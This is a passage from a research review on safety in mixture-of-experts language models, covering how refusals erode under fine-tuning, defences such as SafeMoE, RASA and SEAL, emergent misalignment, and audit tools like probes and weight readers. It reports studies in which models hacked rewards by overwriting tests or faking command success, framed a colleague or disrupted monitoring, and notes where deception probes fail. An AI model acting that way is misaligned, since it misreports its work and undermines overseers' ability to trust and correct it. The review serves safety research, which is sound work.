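This matters for safety only if refusals depend on which experts run. In *SafeStart*, Baghaei Potraghloo, Shokoufa and colleagues (2026) tested this without fine-tuning by running nine sparse models with about two thirds of the usual number of experts per token, a common way to speed up generation. When harmful requests also told the model not to refuse, the share of harmful answers rose significantly for three models, by 6.6 percentage points for DeepSeek-V2-Lite, 9.5 for OLMoE and 18.4 for Qwen1.5-MoE. Accuracy on MMLU, a test of general knowledge, fell by less than two points. The other six models showed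 no significant rise, and one of them, Qwen3-30B-A3B, became safer.

The three affected models don't rescale their gate weights after selection, so running fewer experts also shrinks the layer's output. That can't be the whole explanation, because two of the unaffected models don't rescale them either.

Most of the change arose while the model processed the prompt and generated its first few tokens. When Baghaei Potraghloo and colleagues ran the usual number of experts for the prompt and first eight tokens, then fewer for the rest, the rate of harmful answers stayed within about two points of the original. This fits the idea that safety training acts mainly on the start of a response. The result also means a refusal test should use the same number of experts per token as the deployed model.

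### Whether a few experts carry refusals

In *Defending MoE LLMs against Harmful Fine-Tuning via Safety Routing Alignment*, Kim, Song and colleagues (2025) start from the view that safety depends on a few experts. They cite earlier studies in which harmful requests consistently went to certain experts, and models became less safe without those experts.

Marbut, Wheeler and Olson (2026), in *Decomposing Refusal Steering in Mixture-of-Experts Models*, found that refusal signals in three sparse models were spread unevenly across experts and layers and partly bypassed the experts. Knowing which experts the router selected more often for harmful prompts did little to show where those signals were strongest. Marbut and colleagues suggest that experts store learned refusals while attention applies safety instructions from the system prompt (the developer's standing instructions to the model). They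 did not test attention separately, so its role is still a hypothesis.

These findings can be compatible, because removing an expert can break a refusal even if the refusal comes from elsewhere in the model. The *SafeStart* results also suggest that where refusal comes from differs between models. This matters for defences because they have to protect the right part of the model, and the next three methods each choose a different part.

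### SafeMoE: keeping the original routing

Kim and colleagues measure how far fine-tuning changes the routing of harmful requests. They take the router's probabilities at the last token of a request, before and after training, and compute the divergence

$$d = \sum_i p_i^{\text{orig}} \ln \frac{p_i^{\text{orig}}}{p_i^{\text{tuned}}}$$

If a router's probabilities for three experts go from 0.7, 0.2 and 0.1 to 0.4, 0.4 and 0.2, the divergence is 0.18.

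Kim and colleagues fine-tuned OLMoE, Qwen1.5-MoE and DeepSeek-V2-Lite on 5,500 harmless instructions, and separately on 5,000 dialogue summaries mixed with 500 harmful examples. The divergence and the share of harmful answers rose together during training in both cases, and both rose more when the data included harmful examples. They plot the rise with harmless data and call it "nontrivial", but give no numbers for it.

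The correlation is weaker evidence than it looks, since any two quantities that grow during training will correlate. A better test is to hold the routing in place and see whether refusals survive, which is roughly what their method, SafeMoE, does. It adds a loss that penalises the divergence on 100 harmful instructions, averaged over all layers:

$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{reg}} = \mathbb{E}_{x}\,\mathbb{E}_{\ell}\left[D_{\mathrm{KL}}\Big(\mathrm{softmax}\big(s^{\text{orig}}_{\ell}/\tau\big)\,\Big\|\,\mathrm{softmax}\big(s_{\ell}/\tau\big)\Big)\right]$$

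Here $s_\ell$ are the router's scores in layer $\ell$. A temperature $\tau$ below 1 gives more weight to the top experts. In the example above, $\tau = 0.5$ raises the penalty from 0.18 to 0.48. The software computes the original scores once, before training, and by default applies the penalty once per pass through the data. This adds about 2% to the training time.

The table shows the percentage of harmful answers to JailbreakBench, a set of 100 harmful requests. The first three models were trained on the mixture of summaries and harmful examples, and the others on 500 harmful examples alone. The fourth column gives the best result from four existing defences.

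| Model | Before | Ordinary fine-tuning | Best other defence | SafeMoE |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OLMoE (7B) | 0 | 62 | 13 | 5 |
| Qwen1.5-MoE (14B) | 3 | 49 | 11 | 0 |
| DeepSeek-V2-Lite (16B) | 0 | 70 | 25 | 1 |
| gpt-oss-20b | 2 | 84 | – | 7 |
| Qwen3-30B-A3B | 1 | 67 | – | 4 |
| Phi-3.5-MoE (42B) | 2 | 83 | – | 2 |
| Llama 4 Scout (109B) | 7 | 79 | – | 3 |
| Mixtral-8×22B (141B) | 7 | 78 | – | 8 |

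The effect is large and consistent, and the first three models lost at most one point on the summaries. Kim and colleagues tested the larger models on general knowledge and reasoning. Mixtral-8×22B scored 78.9% before training, 66.5% after ordinary fine-tuning and 78.4% with SafeMoE. SafeMoE recovered little of the loss on gpt-oss-20b, which scored 85.4% before training, 77.5% after ordinary fine-tuning and 79.6% with the method.

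All these runs used LoRA on attention only, so neither the experts nor the router changed. Refusals still collapsed, so changes to attention are enough to cause the collapse, and freezing the router would not have prevented it. When Kim and colleagues trained all of OLMoE's weights on the same mixture, harmful answers reached 58%, about the same as with attention adapters, and SafeMoE cut them to 2%.

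This makes the cause harder to identify. With attention adapters, fine-tuning can preserve the routing only by keeping the vectors that reach the routers close to the original ones. Those vectors also feed the experts and the later layers, so SafeMoE may protect refusals by preserving the model's internal representation of harmful requests, with the preserved routing as a by-product. Kim and colleagues don't report a direct test, which would force the fine-tuned model to use the original experts on harmful prompts and check whether its refusals return.

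### RASA: repairing experts instead of avoiding them

Preserving the original routing helps only if the original model was safe. In *Routing-Aware Safety Alignment for Mixture-of-Experts Models*, Liang, Wang and colleagues (2026) deal with adversarial prompts that already get past a model's refusals. They argue that when the whole model is fine-tuned to refuse these prompts, which is the obvious remedy, a sparse model can satisfy the training in a misleading way.

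Suppose one expert in a layer contributes to unsafe answers and another to refusals. Training can lower the loss by changing the first expert, or by changing the router so that it sends harmful prompts to the second. If only the router changes, the model scores well on the safety test, but a differently worded prompt may still reach the unsafe expert. Liang and colleagues call this rerouting an alignment shortcut.

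To test for it, they trained OLMoE to refuse three kinds of adversarial prompt, then made the trained model use the original model's expert selections while it processed each prompt. The figures are percentages of safe responses, and RASA is their own method.

| Prompts | Original model | Full fine-tuning | Full fine-tuning, original routing | RASA | RASA, original routing |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
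| First kind | 47 | 99 | 61 | 100 | 94 |
| Second kind | 10 | 100 | 54 | 100 | 96 |
| Third kind | 24 | 100 | 55 | 100 | 96 |

Full fine-tuning kept between a quarter and a half of its improvement with the old routing, so part of the improvement depended on new routes, but a good part was in the weights. The rerouting was also milder than "bypass" suggests, since the fully fine-tuned model still selected the suspect experts 82–85% as often as the original did.

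The test also favours RASA. Full fine-tuning adapts the router and the experts to each other, so restoring the original routing could disrupt the model in ways unrelated to safety. RASA trains its experts with the router frozen, so they should work well with the original routing. Measuring the fully fine-tuned model's ordinary ability under the original routing would show whether the change had disrupted it.

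RASA works on pairs of prompts that make the same harmful request, one plain and refused, the other adversarial and answered. It scores expert $e$ in layer $\ell$ by how much more often the adversarial prompts activate it:

$$\Delta_{\ell,e} = P(\text{active} \mid \text{adversarial}) - P(\text{active} \mid \text{refused})$$

An expert active for 30% of the adversarial prompts and 12% of the refused ones scores 0.18. Training then alternates between two phases:

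1. With the router frozen, the highest-scoring 10–15% of experts learn to produce refusals to the adversarial prompts.
2. With the experts frozen, the router learns to treat adversarial prompts like the refused ones. The loss is the divergence between the average routing probabilities of the two groups.

In RASA, Liang and colleagues use "safety-critical" for the high-scoring experts, which are unusually active when refusals fail. This is confusing because Kim and colleagues use the same term for experts that support refusals.

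After training on all three kinds of prompt, OLMoE gave safe responses to 98–100% of them and Qwen3-30B-A3B to 100%, compared with 4–9% for the original Qwen3 model. A stricter second judge model rated 93–96% of OLMoE's responses safe. Training on only one kind of prompt protected poorly against the others. In a harder test, an automated attacker adapted over several turns, and with an extended version of RASA, only about half of the responses were safe.

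General test scores mostly stayed level or rose slightly, but over-refusal, where a model declines harmless requests that merely sound dangerous, increased. On Qwen3-30B-A3B, it rose from 5% to 24%, compared with 50–97% under full fine-tuning. SafeMoE's over-refusal rate, which Kim and colleagues had not measured, was 23% in the same comparison. SafeMoE also left most adversarial prompts unblocked, but that comparison is unfair because SafeMoE preserves the behaviour of a model that was already answering them.

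The evidence that RASA finds the right experts is mixed. Resetting the repaired experts in OLMoE to their original weights cut safe responses from 100% to 31%, while resetting the same number of random experts cut safe responses only to 92%. Most of those random experts had never changed, however, so the comparison proves little. A better test copied only the repaired experts into the original model. This raised safe responses from 10% to 74%, so most of the repair is in the experts and some is in the router.

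The experts RASA selected also look less special on closer inspection. For each kind of prompt, it selected between 234 and 265 different experts over the course of training, and 86–96% of them were in OLMoE's first four layers. Those layers have only 256 experts, so RASA trained at least 200 of them, which is closer to retraining the early layers than to repairing a few faulty experts. When Liang and colleagues ranked experts by average score instead, the top ones were spread almost evenly over all 16 layers. Kim and colleagues, also working on OLMoE, found the largest routing changes in the upper layers. Applying their penalty to only the upper half of the layers protected the model about as well as applying it to every layer.

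### SEAL: using the shared expert

A shared expert runs no matter which experts the router selects, so refusals learned there don't depend on routing. *SEAL* (Meng, Zha and colleagues, 2026) trains LoRA adapters on the shared experts and freezes everything else. At rank 64, the adapters have 20 to 36 million parameters, at most 0.25% of the model.

SEAL uses direct preference optimisation (DPO), which trains on pairs of responses to the same prompt. For a safe response $y_w$ and a harmful one $y_l$, the loss is

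$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{DPO}} = -\ln \sigma\left(\beta\left[\ln\frac{\pi(y_w)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y_w)} - \ln\frac{\pi(y_l)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y_l)}\right]\right)$$

where $\sigma$ is the sigmoid function, $\pi$ is the model in training and $\pi_{\text{ref}}$ is the same model with the adapters switched off. At the start the bracket is zero and the loss is 0.69. If training raises the log-probability of the safe response by 3 and lowers that of the harmful one by 2, the bracket is 5. With $\beta = 0.1$, the loss falls to 0.47.

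Meng and colleagues trained on 41,251 such pairs. To test how well this training survives harmful fine-tuning, they then trained all the weights on 300 harmful examples for three epochs. The table gives the percentage of harmful requests each model answered and its average score on five tests of general ability.

| Model | Harmful answers: original | SEAL | After harmful fine-tuning: original | SEAL | General ability: original | SEAL |
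|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen1.5-MoE | 27.5 | 15.6 | 86.9 | 74.3 | 49.9 | 49.5 |
| DeepSeekMoE-16B | 61.3 | 8.5 | 94.1 | 86.5 | 43.9 | 43.4 |
| GLM-4.7-Flash | 20.7 | 2.4 | 77.8 | 48.9 | 61.5 | 60.8 |
| Qwen3.5-35B-A3B | 5.8 | 1.1 | 53.2 | 47.1 | 69.6 | 69.2 |

Before harmful fine-tuning, SEAL is effective and takes little compute, although none of the five ability tests measures over-refusal. After it, the protected models are still safer than the unprotected ones, mostly because they started out safer. If the same requests were used before and after fine-tuning, harmful answers rose by 59 points on Qwen1.5-MoE with or without SEAL, and on Qwen3.5 by 46 points with it and 47 without. GLM-4.7-Flash was the only model on which the rise was clearly smaller with SEAL. The router cannot bypass an always-active expert, but further training can still change that expert's weights.

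SEAL++, a variant of SEAL, penalises changes to neurons in the shared expert that react strongly to harmful text. After harmful fine-tuning, it did 13 points better than SEAL on Qwen3.5 and 10 points worse on GLM-4.7-Flash. Differences of that size in opposite directions may be due to chance, so these results are little help in choosing between the two methods.

The choice of the shared expert seems to matter. On Qwen1.5-MoE, training three routed experts per layer, with about the same number of parameters, reduced harmful answers only from 27.5% to 22.2%, compared with 13.1% for SEAL++. Training the shared and routed experts together reduced them to 8.2%. An adapter on the shared expert gets a gradient from every token, which probably explains much of the difference, and these results don't show that the original refusals were stored there.

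SEAL had a side effect on Qwen3.5, whose shared expert is about a tenth as wide as the one in Qwen1.5-MoE. When Meng and colleagues disabled parts of the routed experts, the protected model answered 13.2% of harmful requests, compared with 5.9% for the unprotected model. They write in their abstract that combining SEAL with router-level defences cuts harmful answers to 4.8%, but in their results that figure comes from training shared and routed experts together, and they leave tests with router-level defences for future work. SEAL can't be used on Qwen3-235B-A22B or gpt-oss-120b because they have no shared experts.

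### No comparison with a dense model

Harmful answers from Qwen3-30B-A3B rose from 1% to 67% after fine-tuning, which shows that a sparse model's refusals can erode. None of the three studies fine-tunes a dense model on the same data, so they don't show whether a sparse model's refusals erode faster than a dense model's or for a different reason. In the original 2024 work, fine-tuning on ten examples weakened refusals by a comparable amount.

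The same gap affects Kim and colleagues' claim that existing defences do worse on sparse models because those defences assume all parameters are always active. But the LoRA adapters in those experiments were on attention, which is always active. Without results for the same defences on a dense model, we can't rule out that they are simply weak.

The evidence is thinnest for fine-tuning on harmless data, which matters most to ordinary users. It covers one dataset and three models of at most 16 billion parameters. Kim and colleagues trained two models above 100 billion parameters, but only on harmful examples and with 4-bit weights. Those two models have far fewer experts per layer than DeepSeek-V3 or Qwen3-235B-A22B. RASA's largest model has 47 billion parameters and SEAL's has 35 billion.

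By Qwen Team's five-to-one rule of thumb, Qwen3-30B-A3B should be about as capable as a dense model with 16 billion parameters. A useful and affordable control would be to fine-tune both models on the same harmless dataset, using attention adapters of the same rank and several seeds, and measure refusals, over-refusal and general ability before and after. Repeating the sparse runs with SafeMoE's penalty, and then with the original routing forced at test time, would show how much of any difference between the two models comes from the router.

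## Whether other safety findings from dense models carry over

Researchers have studied refusal and several other safety topics mostly on dense models. For most of these other topics, there is now some evidence from sparse open-weight models, but very few experiments compare a sparse and a dense model that are otherwise alike.

### Emergent misalignment

In 2025, Betley and colleagues fine-tuned OpenAI's GPT-4o to write insecure code. The model then expressed hostile views on unrelated subjects, including a wish to harm people. This effect, where narrow harmful training produces broad misbehaviour, is called emergent misalignment. OpenAI hasn't published GPT-4o's architecture, so the original result can't be counted as a finding about dense models.

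Schreiber and Goldstein (2026), in *Overtrained, Not Misaligned*, repeated the experiment on 12 open models. They trained each model with rank-32 LoRA on 5,400 examples of insecure code, and a second copy on secure code as a control. Both copies then completed 240 unfinished sentences, such as "If someone betrayed me after I trusted them, I would", and another model scored the completions from 0 to 10. The measure is the drop in the average score:

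$$\Delta = \text{score after secure code} - \text{score after insecure code}$$

The table gives the drop for each of two random seeds. The last column counts the seeds with a statistically significant drop.

| Model | Type | Total | Active | Seed 1 | Seed 2 | Significant |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-V3.1 | Sparse | 671B | 37B | 3.06 | 4.42 | 2 |
| Qwen3-235B | Sparse | 235B | 22B | 1.02 | 1.21 | 2 |
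| DeepSeek-V3.1-Base | Sparse | 671B | 37B | 1.34 | 2.29 | 1 |
| Llama-3.1-70B | Dense | 70B | 70B | 0.99 | 2.06 | 1 |
| Qwen3-30B-Base | Sparse | 30B | 3B | 0.34 | 1.00 | 1 |
| Qwen3-30B-Instruct | Sparse | 30B | 3B | 0.29 | 0.24 | 0 |
| gpt-oss-120b | Sparse | 117B | 5B | 0.11 | 0.35 | 0 |
| gpt-oss-20b | Sparse | 21B | 4B | −1.46 | −0.48 | 0 |
| Llama-3.3-70B-Instruct | Dense | 70B | 70B | 0.33 | −0.37 | 0 |
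| Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct | Dense | 8B | 8B | 0.22 | 0.18 | 0 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | Dense | 8B | 8B | 0.07 | – | 0 |
| Qwen3-4B-Instruct | Dense | 4B | 4B | −0.28 | 0.28 | 0 |

Emergent misalignment replicates on sparse models, and the only two open models that showed it with both seeds are sparse. Schreiber and Goldstein attribute the pattern to size, citing a correlation of 0.67 between the drop and the number of parameters. But they count total parameters, and every open model above 70 billion in their study is sparse. The two 70-billion Llama models are the largest by active parameters, and only one of them showed the effect, with one seed. The effects of size, sparsity and model family can't be separated here, and they acknowledge that a few models or the choice of families could account for the correlation.

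The null results don't mean that gpt-oss or the small Qwen3 models are immune. All 12 models that Schreiber and Goldstein tested became significantly more misaligned after training on reckless medical advice, although the benchmark also covers human safety and so overlaps with the training. *Reward hacking without egregious misalignment* (Yudelson and Ivanov, 2026) reports that supervised fine-tuning produced emergent misalignment in gpt-oss-120b. Results on dense models also depend on the data. Schreiber and Goldstein cite an earlier study in which Qwen3-32B showed no misalignment after training on insecure code but about 42% after training on medical data.

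Stopping training early often prevented misalignment. DeepSeek-V3.1 had learned at least 93% of the coding task by step 8 of 40, before any statistically significant misalignment appeared. For Qwen3-235B, the last checkpoint without significant misalignment had learned 97% of the task with one seed but only 75% with the other. A larger test might have detected misalignment earlier.

In principle, routing could limit how far narrow training spreads, because a question may go to experts that the insecure code hardly used. In a dense model, every question passes through all the weights that training on the code changed. If two tokens each selected 8 of 128 experts at random, they would share an average of half an expert per layer. Real routing overlaps far more, as ElKady and colleagues found in the first 28 layers of their Qwen3 model, and attention adapters affect every token regardless of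 routing. Schreiber and Goldstein adapted attention and the experts together. Training adapters on each alone would show whether the placement matters.

### Reward hacking

A model hacks its reward when it earns a high grade without doing the task, for example by overwriting the tests that check its code. Dense models readily learn to do this. In *From Rebound to Remedy* (2026), reinforcement learning in a hackable coding environment led to hack rates of 79.0% for Qwen3-4B and 75.2% for Qwen3-8B. *Countdown-Code* (2026) tested whether hacking carries over to other tasks. On HumanEval, a separate set of programming problems, Qwen3-8B's hack rate was 3% after supervised fine-tuning and 17% after reinforcement learning.

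The closest thing to a dense-sparse comparison is a UK AI Security Institute paper, *(Some) Natural Emergent Misalignment from Reward Hacking in Non-Production RL* (Golechha, Black and Bloom, 2026), which used the same reinforcement learning pipeline on dense Olmo 3 models with 7 and 32 billion parameters and on both gpt-oss models. In one version, the prompt described three possible hacks and told the model not to use them. All four models still learned to hack under most settings. In another version, the models first trained on about 70,000 synthetic documents describing the hacks, and the prompt didn't mention them. Only the two Olmo models learned to hack in that version.

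Golechha and colleagues averaged results from six tests of broader misbehaviour, such as disrupting a monitoring system or framing a colleague. When the prompt described the hacks, the highest averages they list were 6.4% for the larger Olmo model, 4.3% for the smaller one and 4.1% for gpt-oss-20b, while gpt-oss-120b hardly changed. After training on the documents, the smaller Olmo model averaged 12.8%, almost entirely because it framed the colleague in 65% of cases.

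The Olmo models look more susceptible than the gpt-oss models, but in the document experiment they started as pretrained models with no safety training, whereas the gpt-oss models had already been through all of OpenAI's post-training. The difference is unlikely to come from a general failure to train sparse models, because gpt-oss learned to hack in the same pipeline when the prompt described how.

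Yudelson and Ivanov trained gpt-oss-120b and Moonshot AI's Kimi K2.5, another sparse model, without giving them any information about the hacks, and both models still found some. In one environment, gpt-oss-120b replaced the program that runs shell commands with a dummy that always reported success. Yet the same six tests showed almost no broad misalignment before or after training, except that Kimi K2.5 sometimes failed one of them from the start. Since supervised fine-tuning did misalign both models, the training method seems to matter, and sparsity alone can't explain the result.

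Near the end of the gpt-oss-120b run, a small fraction of rollouts contained random tokens. Yudelson and Ivanov discarded that part of the run and suspect their hyperparameters were the cause. A growing gap between the engines may also be the cause, and the divergence logs described earlier could help to check this.

*It's Just a Small Weapon* (2026) tested whether character training, which teaches a model a set of rules or values, would keep gpt-oss-20b from hacking during later reinforcement learning in hackable environments. The model still hacked on tasks whose tests contradict the instructions, where cheating is the only way to pass.

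Hack rates from different studies are hard to compare. EleutherAI's *Investigating reward hacking* found no high rates in any run that was feasible to study, and many of the apparent hacks were honest solutions with bugs that incomplete tests had missed. It is safe to conclude that sparse models can learn reward hacking, as dense ones can. In both groups, it then spreads to other behaviour in some cases but not others, and none of these experiments isolates the effect of routing.

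### Hidden behaviours for testing audits

Researchers test whether an audit would catch a dangerous model by training a model with a known hidden behaviour and asking auditors to find that behaviour. AuditBench is a benchmark made of such models. A tool for the dense Qwen3-14B scores 0.728 on it, according to the model page *LoRAcle KL-distill N=11k*.

The evidence from sparse models is less direct. The synthetic documents of Golechha and colleagues taught the gpt-oss models about the hacks, but the models didn't use them without hints in the prompt. A method that implants a behaviour in a dense model may therefore implant only the facts in a sparse one that has already had extensive post-training. The published gpt-oss checkpoints from both reward-hacking studies could serve as test cases, though Yudelson and Ivanov's would be easy ones because their model often wrote "let's cheat" in its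 reasoning.

Models trained as test cases for auditing may be unrealistically easy to audit, whatever their architecture. *Narrow Finetuning Leaves Clearly Readable Traces in Activation Differences* (2025) compares a model's activations on the same text before and after fine-tuning, and finds that the differences reveal the subject of the training. Mixing in ordinary chat data weakened these traces but didn't remove them.

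In a sparse model, a difference between the fine-tuned and original versions can come from changed weights or changed routing. The test that Liang and colleagues used for refusals, which forces the fine-tuned model to use the original model's experts, would separate these two causes. The results on implanted knowledge partly carry over to sparse models, but how well audits find hidden behaviours in sparse models is still largely untested.

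### Probes

A linear probe is a small classifier that reads a model's activations. It usually reads the residual stream, the running vector $h$ to which each layer adds its output. *Telling FIBS* (2026), which uses probes to detect sabotage and deception, gives the score as

$$s = \frac{w^{\top}h}{\kappa} + b$$

where the probe learns $w$ and $b$, and $\kappa$ is a fixed scale. A positive score marks a falsehood.

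Sparse models also have a residual stream, so probes work on them without modification. But a change of expert can move $h$ abruptly. In the earlier near-tie, switching one expert changed a layer's output from (2.92, 0.54) to (2.92, −0.54). A probe that read only the second number would give a different result, although the text and the weights were the same. In practice, the other layers' contributions dilute the effect. A probe trained on activations from one engine still needs testing in the engine that will run the model, since the two engines often select different experts.

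*Pressure-Testing Deception Probes in LLMs* (2026) reports that a probe on a 1-billion-parameter model scored 0.999 on clean data, where 1 is perfect separation of honest from deceptive answers and 0.5 is chance. The paper also retests its probes on answers in eight unusual styles, such as pirate talk and sarcasm, because a probe may have learned the wording instead of the deception.

*Confidently Deceptive* (2026) applied the same kind of probe to a 64-layer Qwen model and a 24-layer gpt-oss model. On gpt-oss, changing only the prompt changed the probe's score as much as switching from an honest to a deceptive response did. The probe was therefore partly detecting the prompt, which is also a risk with dense models.

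*Breaking Bad* (2026) studies a direction in activation space linked to reward hacking. In gpt-oss-20b, activations moved further along this direction as failed attempts at a task accumulated. But the direction was valid only at the tokens that separate turns of a conversation, so a monitor that read every token would be unreliable. Probing carries over to sparse models, but its limits have to be checked for each model.

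### Steering vectors

Steering adds a chosen vector $d$, multiplied by a strength $\alpha$, to the activations while the model runs. In a dense model, this pushes the computation towards a behaviour such as honesty. In a sparse model, it also changes the scores of any router that receives the vector:

$$(x + \alpha d)\,W_r = s + \alpha\, dW_r$$

If the four experts have scores of 2.0, 0.9, 1.0 and −1.0, and steering adds 0.2 to only the second score, expert 2 replaces expert 3. The output then reflects both the intended effect of steering and an accidental change of expert.

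*RARE* (2026) identifies this problem and uses a projection to make steering independent of the router. It tests the method on harmfulness, truthfulness and factual editing in six sparse models. The simplest way to keep steering from changing which experts one layer selects would be to remove every part of $d$ that affects the router's scores, so that $dW_r = 0$. In Qwen3-30B-A3B, this imposes 128 conditions on a vector of 2,048 numbers, which leaves at least 1,920 dimensions for steering. Routers in later layers would still receive a changed vector.

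Steering individual experts is harder. Marbut and colleagues found that rarely selected experts had produced too few outputs to compute a reliable steering direction, so they ran every expert on every token to collect more. This gives enough data for each expert, but some of it comes from tokens the router would never have sent to that expert.

Steering experiments also need controls. *Breaking Bad* tested random directions on gpt-oss-20b, and one of them seems to have reduced hacking simply by making the model reason for longer. Steering works on sparse models, but the method has to change. Comparisons with a random vector should also record which experts the router selects.

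### Sparse autoencoders

A sparse autoencoder rewrites an activation vector as a combination of a few features from a large learned dictionary. Researchers hope each feature corresponds to something they can recognise, such as Chinese text. "Sparse" here means that only a few features are active, and is unrelated to experts.

Qwen Team's *Qwen-Scope* (2026) provides autoencoders, all trained on the residual stream with the same pipeline, for every layer of five dense and two sparse Qwen models. For the dense models, the autoencoders have 16 times as many features as the activation vector has dimensions. For the sparse models, Qwen Team added a second version with 64 times as many features as dimensions to capture finer detail. For Qwen3-30B-A3B-Base, the second version has about 128,000 features instead of 32,000.

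This is a replication in the sense that the tool can be built for both architectures. Researchers could also use the release to compare how accurately the dictionaries reconstruct the activations of Qwen3-1.7B-Base and Qwen3-30B-A3B-Base. The two models have activation vectors of the same length, and each has a dictionary of 32,000 features with 50 active at a time.

An autoencoder on the residual stream receives the sum of the experts' outputs, so it doesn't identify which expert produced a feature. Fine-tuning can also produce combinations of experts that were absent from the autoencoder's training data. Researchers should measure the autoencoder's reconstruction error again on the fine-tuned model before interpreting the features.

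### Reading the weights directly

An auditor can also compare the weights before and after fine-tuning, without running the fine-tuned model. In *LoRAcles* (2026), De Schamphelaere, Bauer and colleagues train language models to take a LoRA adapter as input and answer questions about what the model learned in fine-tuning. They built these readers for two dense models, Qwen3-14B and Llama-3.3-70B, and report the best results so far on AuditBench. They warn that the readers hallucinate and pick up only the most obvious changes.

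The model page *LoRAcle* presents what it calls the first such reader for a sparse model, Qwen3-Coder-30B-A3B. The reader has to compress the changes to 128 experts per layer into a manageable input. Averaging them doesn't work. If training moves one expert by +1 in some direction and another by −1, the average is zero, although both have changed. The developer reports that averaging weakened the signal about a hundredfold. The reader instead uses a sum in which opposite changes can't cancel. For the matrices that read from the residual stream, it is

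$$G = \sum_{e=1}^{128} (\Delta W_e)^{\top} \Delta W_e$$

where $\Delta W_e$ is the change to one of expert $e$'s matrices. In the example, the sum is 1 + 1 = 2. The software keeps the 16 strongest directions of $G$. With seven kinds of matrix and 48 layers, each fine-tune becomes 16 × 7 × 48 = 5,376 vectors, which the software adds to the activations of a frozen Qwen3-Coder model with the reader's own adapter.

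The test measured how well the reader predicted correct answers about 181 held-out fine-tunes. Its loss was 1.80 nats per token with a fine-tune's own vectors, 2.49 with random vectors, and 2.68 with vectors from a different fine-tune. The published score is the gap between 1.80 and 2.68. A dense counterpart, *loracle-olmo3-32b-v3 (injection gain α=2)*, has a published score on the same measure.

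| Model | Fine-tunes in training | Held-out fine-tunes | Loss, own vectors | Loss, another's vectors | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-Coder-30B-A3B (sparse) | about 13,400 | 181 | 1.80 | 2.68 | 0.87 |
| Olmo-3.1-32B (dense) | 27,398 | 150 | 1.93 | 2.47 | 0.54 |

A gap of 0.87 nats means that each correct token was, on average, about 2.4 times as probable with the right vectors as with the wrong ones. For the dense model, the factor was 1.7. This difference doesn't show that sparse models are easier to read, because the two readers use different model families and different amounts of training data, and the dense score depends heavily on how strongly the software injects the vectors. At the strength used for the sparse model, the dense model's gap was about zero.

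Weight reading therefore works on at least one sparse model, according to its developer's own measurements. The fine-tunes used for testing, like those used for training, taught topics from small sets of documents, and there is no AuditBench score for hidden behaviours. The weight reader usually recovers the subject but can attach a fact to the wrong name. Its input leaves out the router, so it would miss a behaviour that came from rerouting tokens. Because $G$ weights experts by how much they changed and not by how often they run, a small change to a frequently used expert may be lost.

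### OpenAI's worst-case study of gpt-oss-120b

*Estimating Worst-Case Frontier Risks of Open-Weight LLMs* (Wallace, Watkins and colleagues, 2025) describes more fully the attacker-style fine-tuning that OpenAI mentions in its model card. The researchers wanted to estimate the most harm that a determined, well-funded attacker could do with gpt-oss-120b in biology and cybersecurity. Testing the released model's refusals can't measure this.

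Wallace and colleagues compared the fine-tuned model with OpenAI's closed o3 and with three open-weight models, DeepSeek-R1-0528, Kimi K2 and Qwen3 Thinking. It did worse overall than o3, which OpenAI had placed below its "High" capability level, but scored slightly higher than the other open models on some biology tests. The researchers concluded that a release might add a little to the biological capabilities already available but wouldn't substantially advance them. This conclusion contributed to OpenAI's decision to publish the weights.

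The other open models weren't fine-tuned in the same way, so the comparison probably overstates how far gpt-oss was ahead. It also covers only the models available in August 2025. Because the other open models are also mixtures of experts, the study isn't evidence about whether sparse models are more or less dangerous to release than dense ones.

### Why comparisons between published results mislead

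Most apparent differences between dense and sparse models have several possible causes. Golechha and colleagues' Olmo and gpt-oss models differed in training data and amount of post-training. Schreiber and Goldstein's largest models were all sparse, and their ranking by size depends on which parameter count one uses. Adapters of the same rank can have 13 times as many trainable parameters in a sparse model as in a dense one of similar ability. Some tools freeze the router and others train it, and a load-balancing loss can change the outcome without anyone intending it.

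Few studies train sparse and dense models on the same data. *MoE-RBench* (2024) added 500 refusal examples to an ordinary instruction dataset and found that harmful answers fell more in sparse models than in dense ones. Schreiber and Goldstein cite a 2025 study in which small sparse models lost less of their safety training than dense ones after fine-tuning on harmless data. Both results concern refusals, and the first predates the models discussed here.

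### A fair comparison with Qwen3

Qwen3-30B-A3B is a good model for a better test because the Qwen Team also released dense models in the same family, although no single one of them is the correct match.

| Matched quantity | Value for Qwen3-30B-A3B | Nearest dense model |
|---|---|---|
| Active parameters | 3.3B | Qwen3-4B |
| Ability, by the five-to-one rule | about 16B | Qwen3-14B |
| Total parameters | 30.5B | Qwen3-32B |

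Comparing the sparse model with all three dense models avoids having to choose one. In an experiment on emergent misalignment, for example, size alone could explain the sparse model's result if it falls within the range of the three dense results. If it is clearly outside that range, something else about the model probably matters.

Next, the experimenter can remove differences in post-training by starting from base versions, where available, and giving every model the same instruction tuning and safety training. According to *Mixture of Experts for Low-Resource LLMs* (2026), Qwen3 was pre-trained on about 36 trillion tokens, so models from this family at least share much of their training background.

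Adapters need more thought. Qwen3-14B has 40 layers, and each unit of rank on all its attention and feed-forward matrices adds 4.0 million parameters. The same placement in Qwen3-30B-A3B adds 52.7 million, but any one token passes through the adapters of only eight experts per layer:

$$835{,}584 + 48 \times 8 \times 3 \times (2{,}048 + 768) = 4{,}079{,}616$$

With equal ranks, each token uses almost the same number of adapter parameters in both models, even though the total number differs by a factor of 13, so equal rank is a sensible default for this pair. A second fine-tuning run on the sparse model, with adapters on attention only, would show whether the result depends on adapting the experts.

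All the models should see the same examples in the same order, with the same batch size. The best learning rate may differ between models, so it is fairer to try several for each, choose by performance on the training task, and compare checkpoints that have learned the task equally well. Otherwise, a model that merely learns faster will look more prone to misalignment. For the main comparison, the router should be frozen and the balancing loss off.

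Each model also needs a control trained on harmless data of the same kind, as in Schreiber and Goldstein's design. The quantity of interest is then a difference between two drops:

$$D = \Delta_{\text{sparse}} - \Delta_{\text{dense}}$$

If insecure code lowers the sparse model's score from 8.5 to 7.5 and the dense model's from 8.8 to 8.2, $D$ is 1.0 − 0.6 = 0.4.

Two seeds aren't enough to detect a difference of that size. Schreiber and Goldstein's drops for Qwen3-30B-Base were 0.34 and 1.00, which suggests a standard deviation of about 0.47 between seeds, though an estimate from two runs is very rough. With $n$ seeds per model, the standard error of $D$ is roughly $0.47\sqrt{2/n}$, so each model needs about seven seeds for a difference of 0.5 to be twice the standard error. Seven is practical because short supervised runs like these take far less compute than reinforcement learning.

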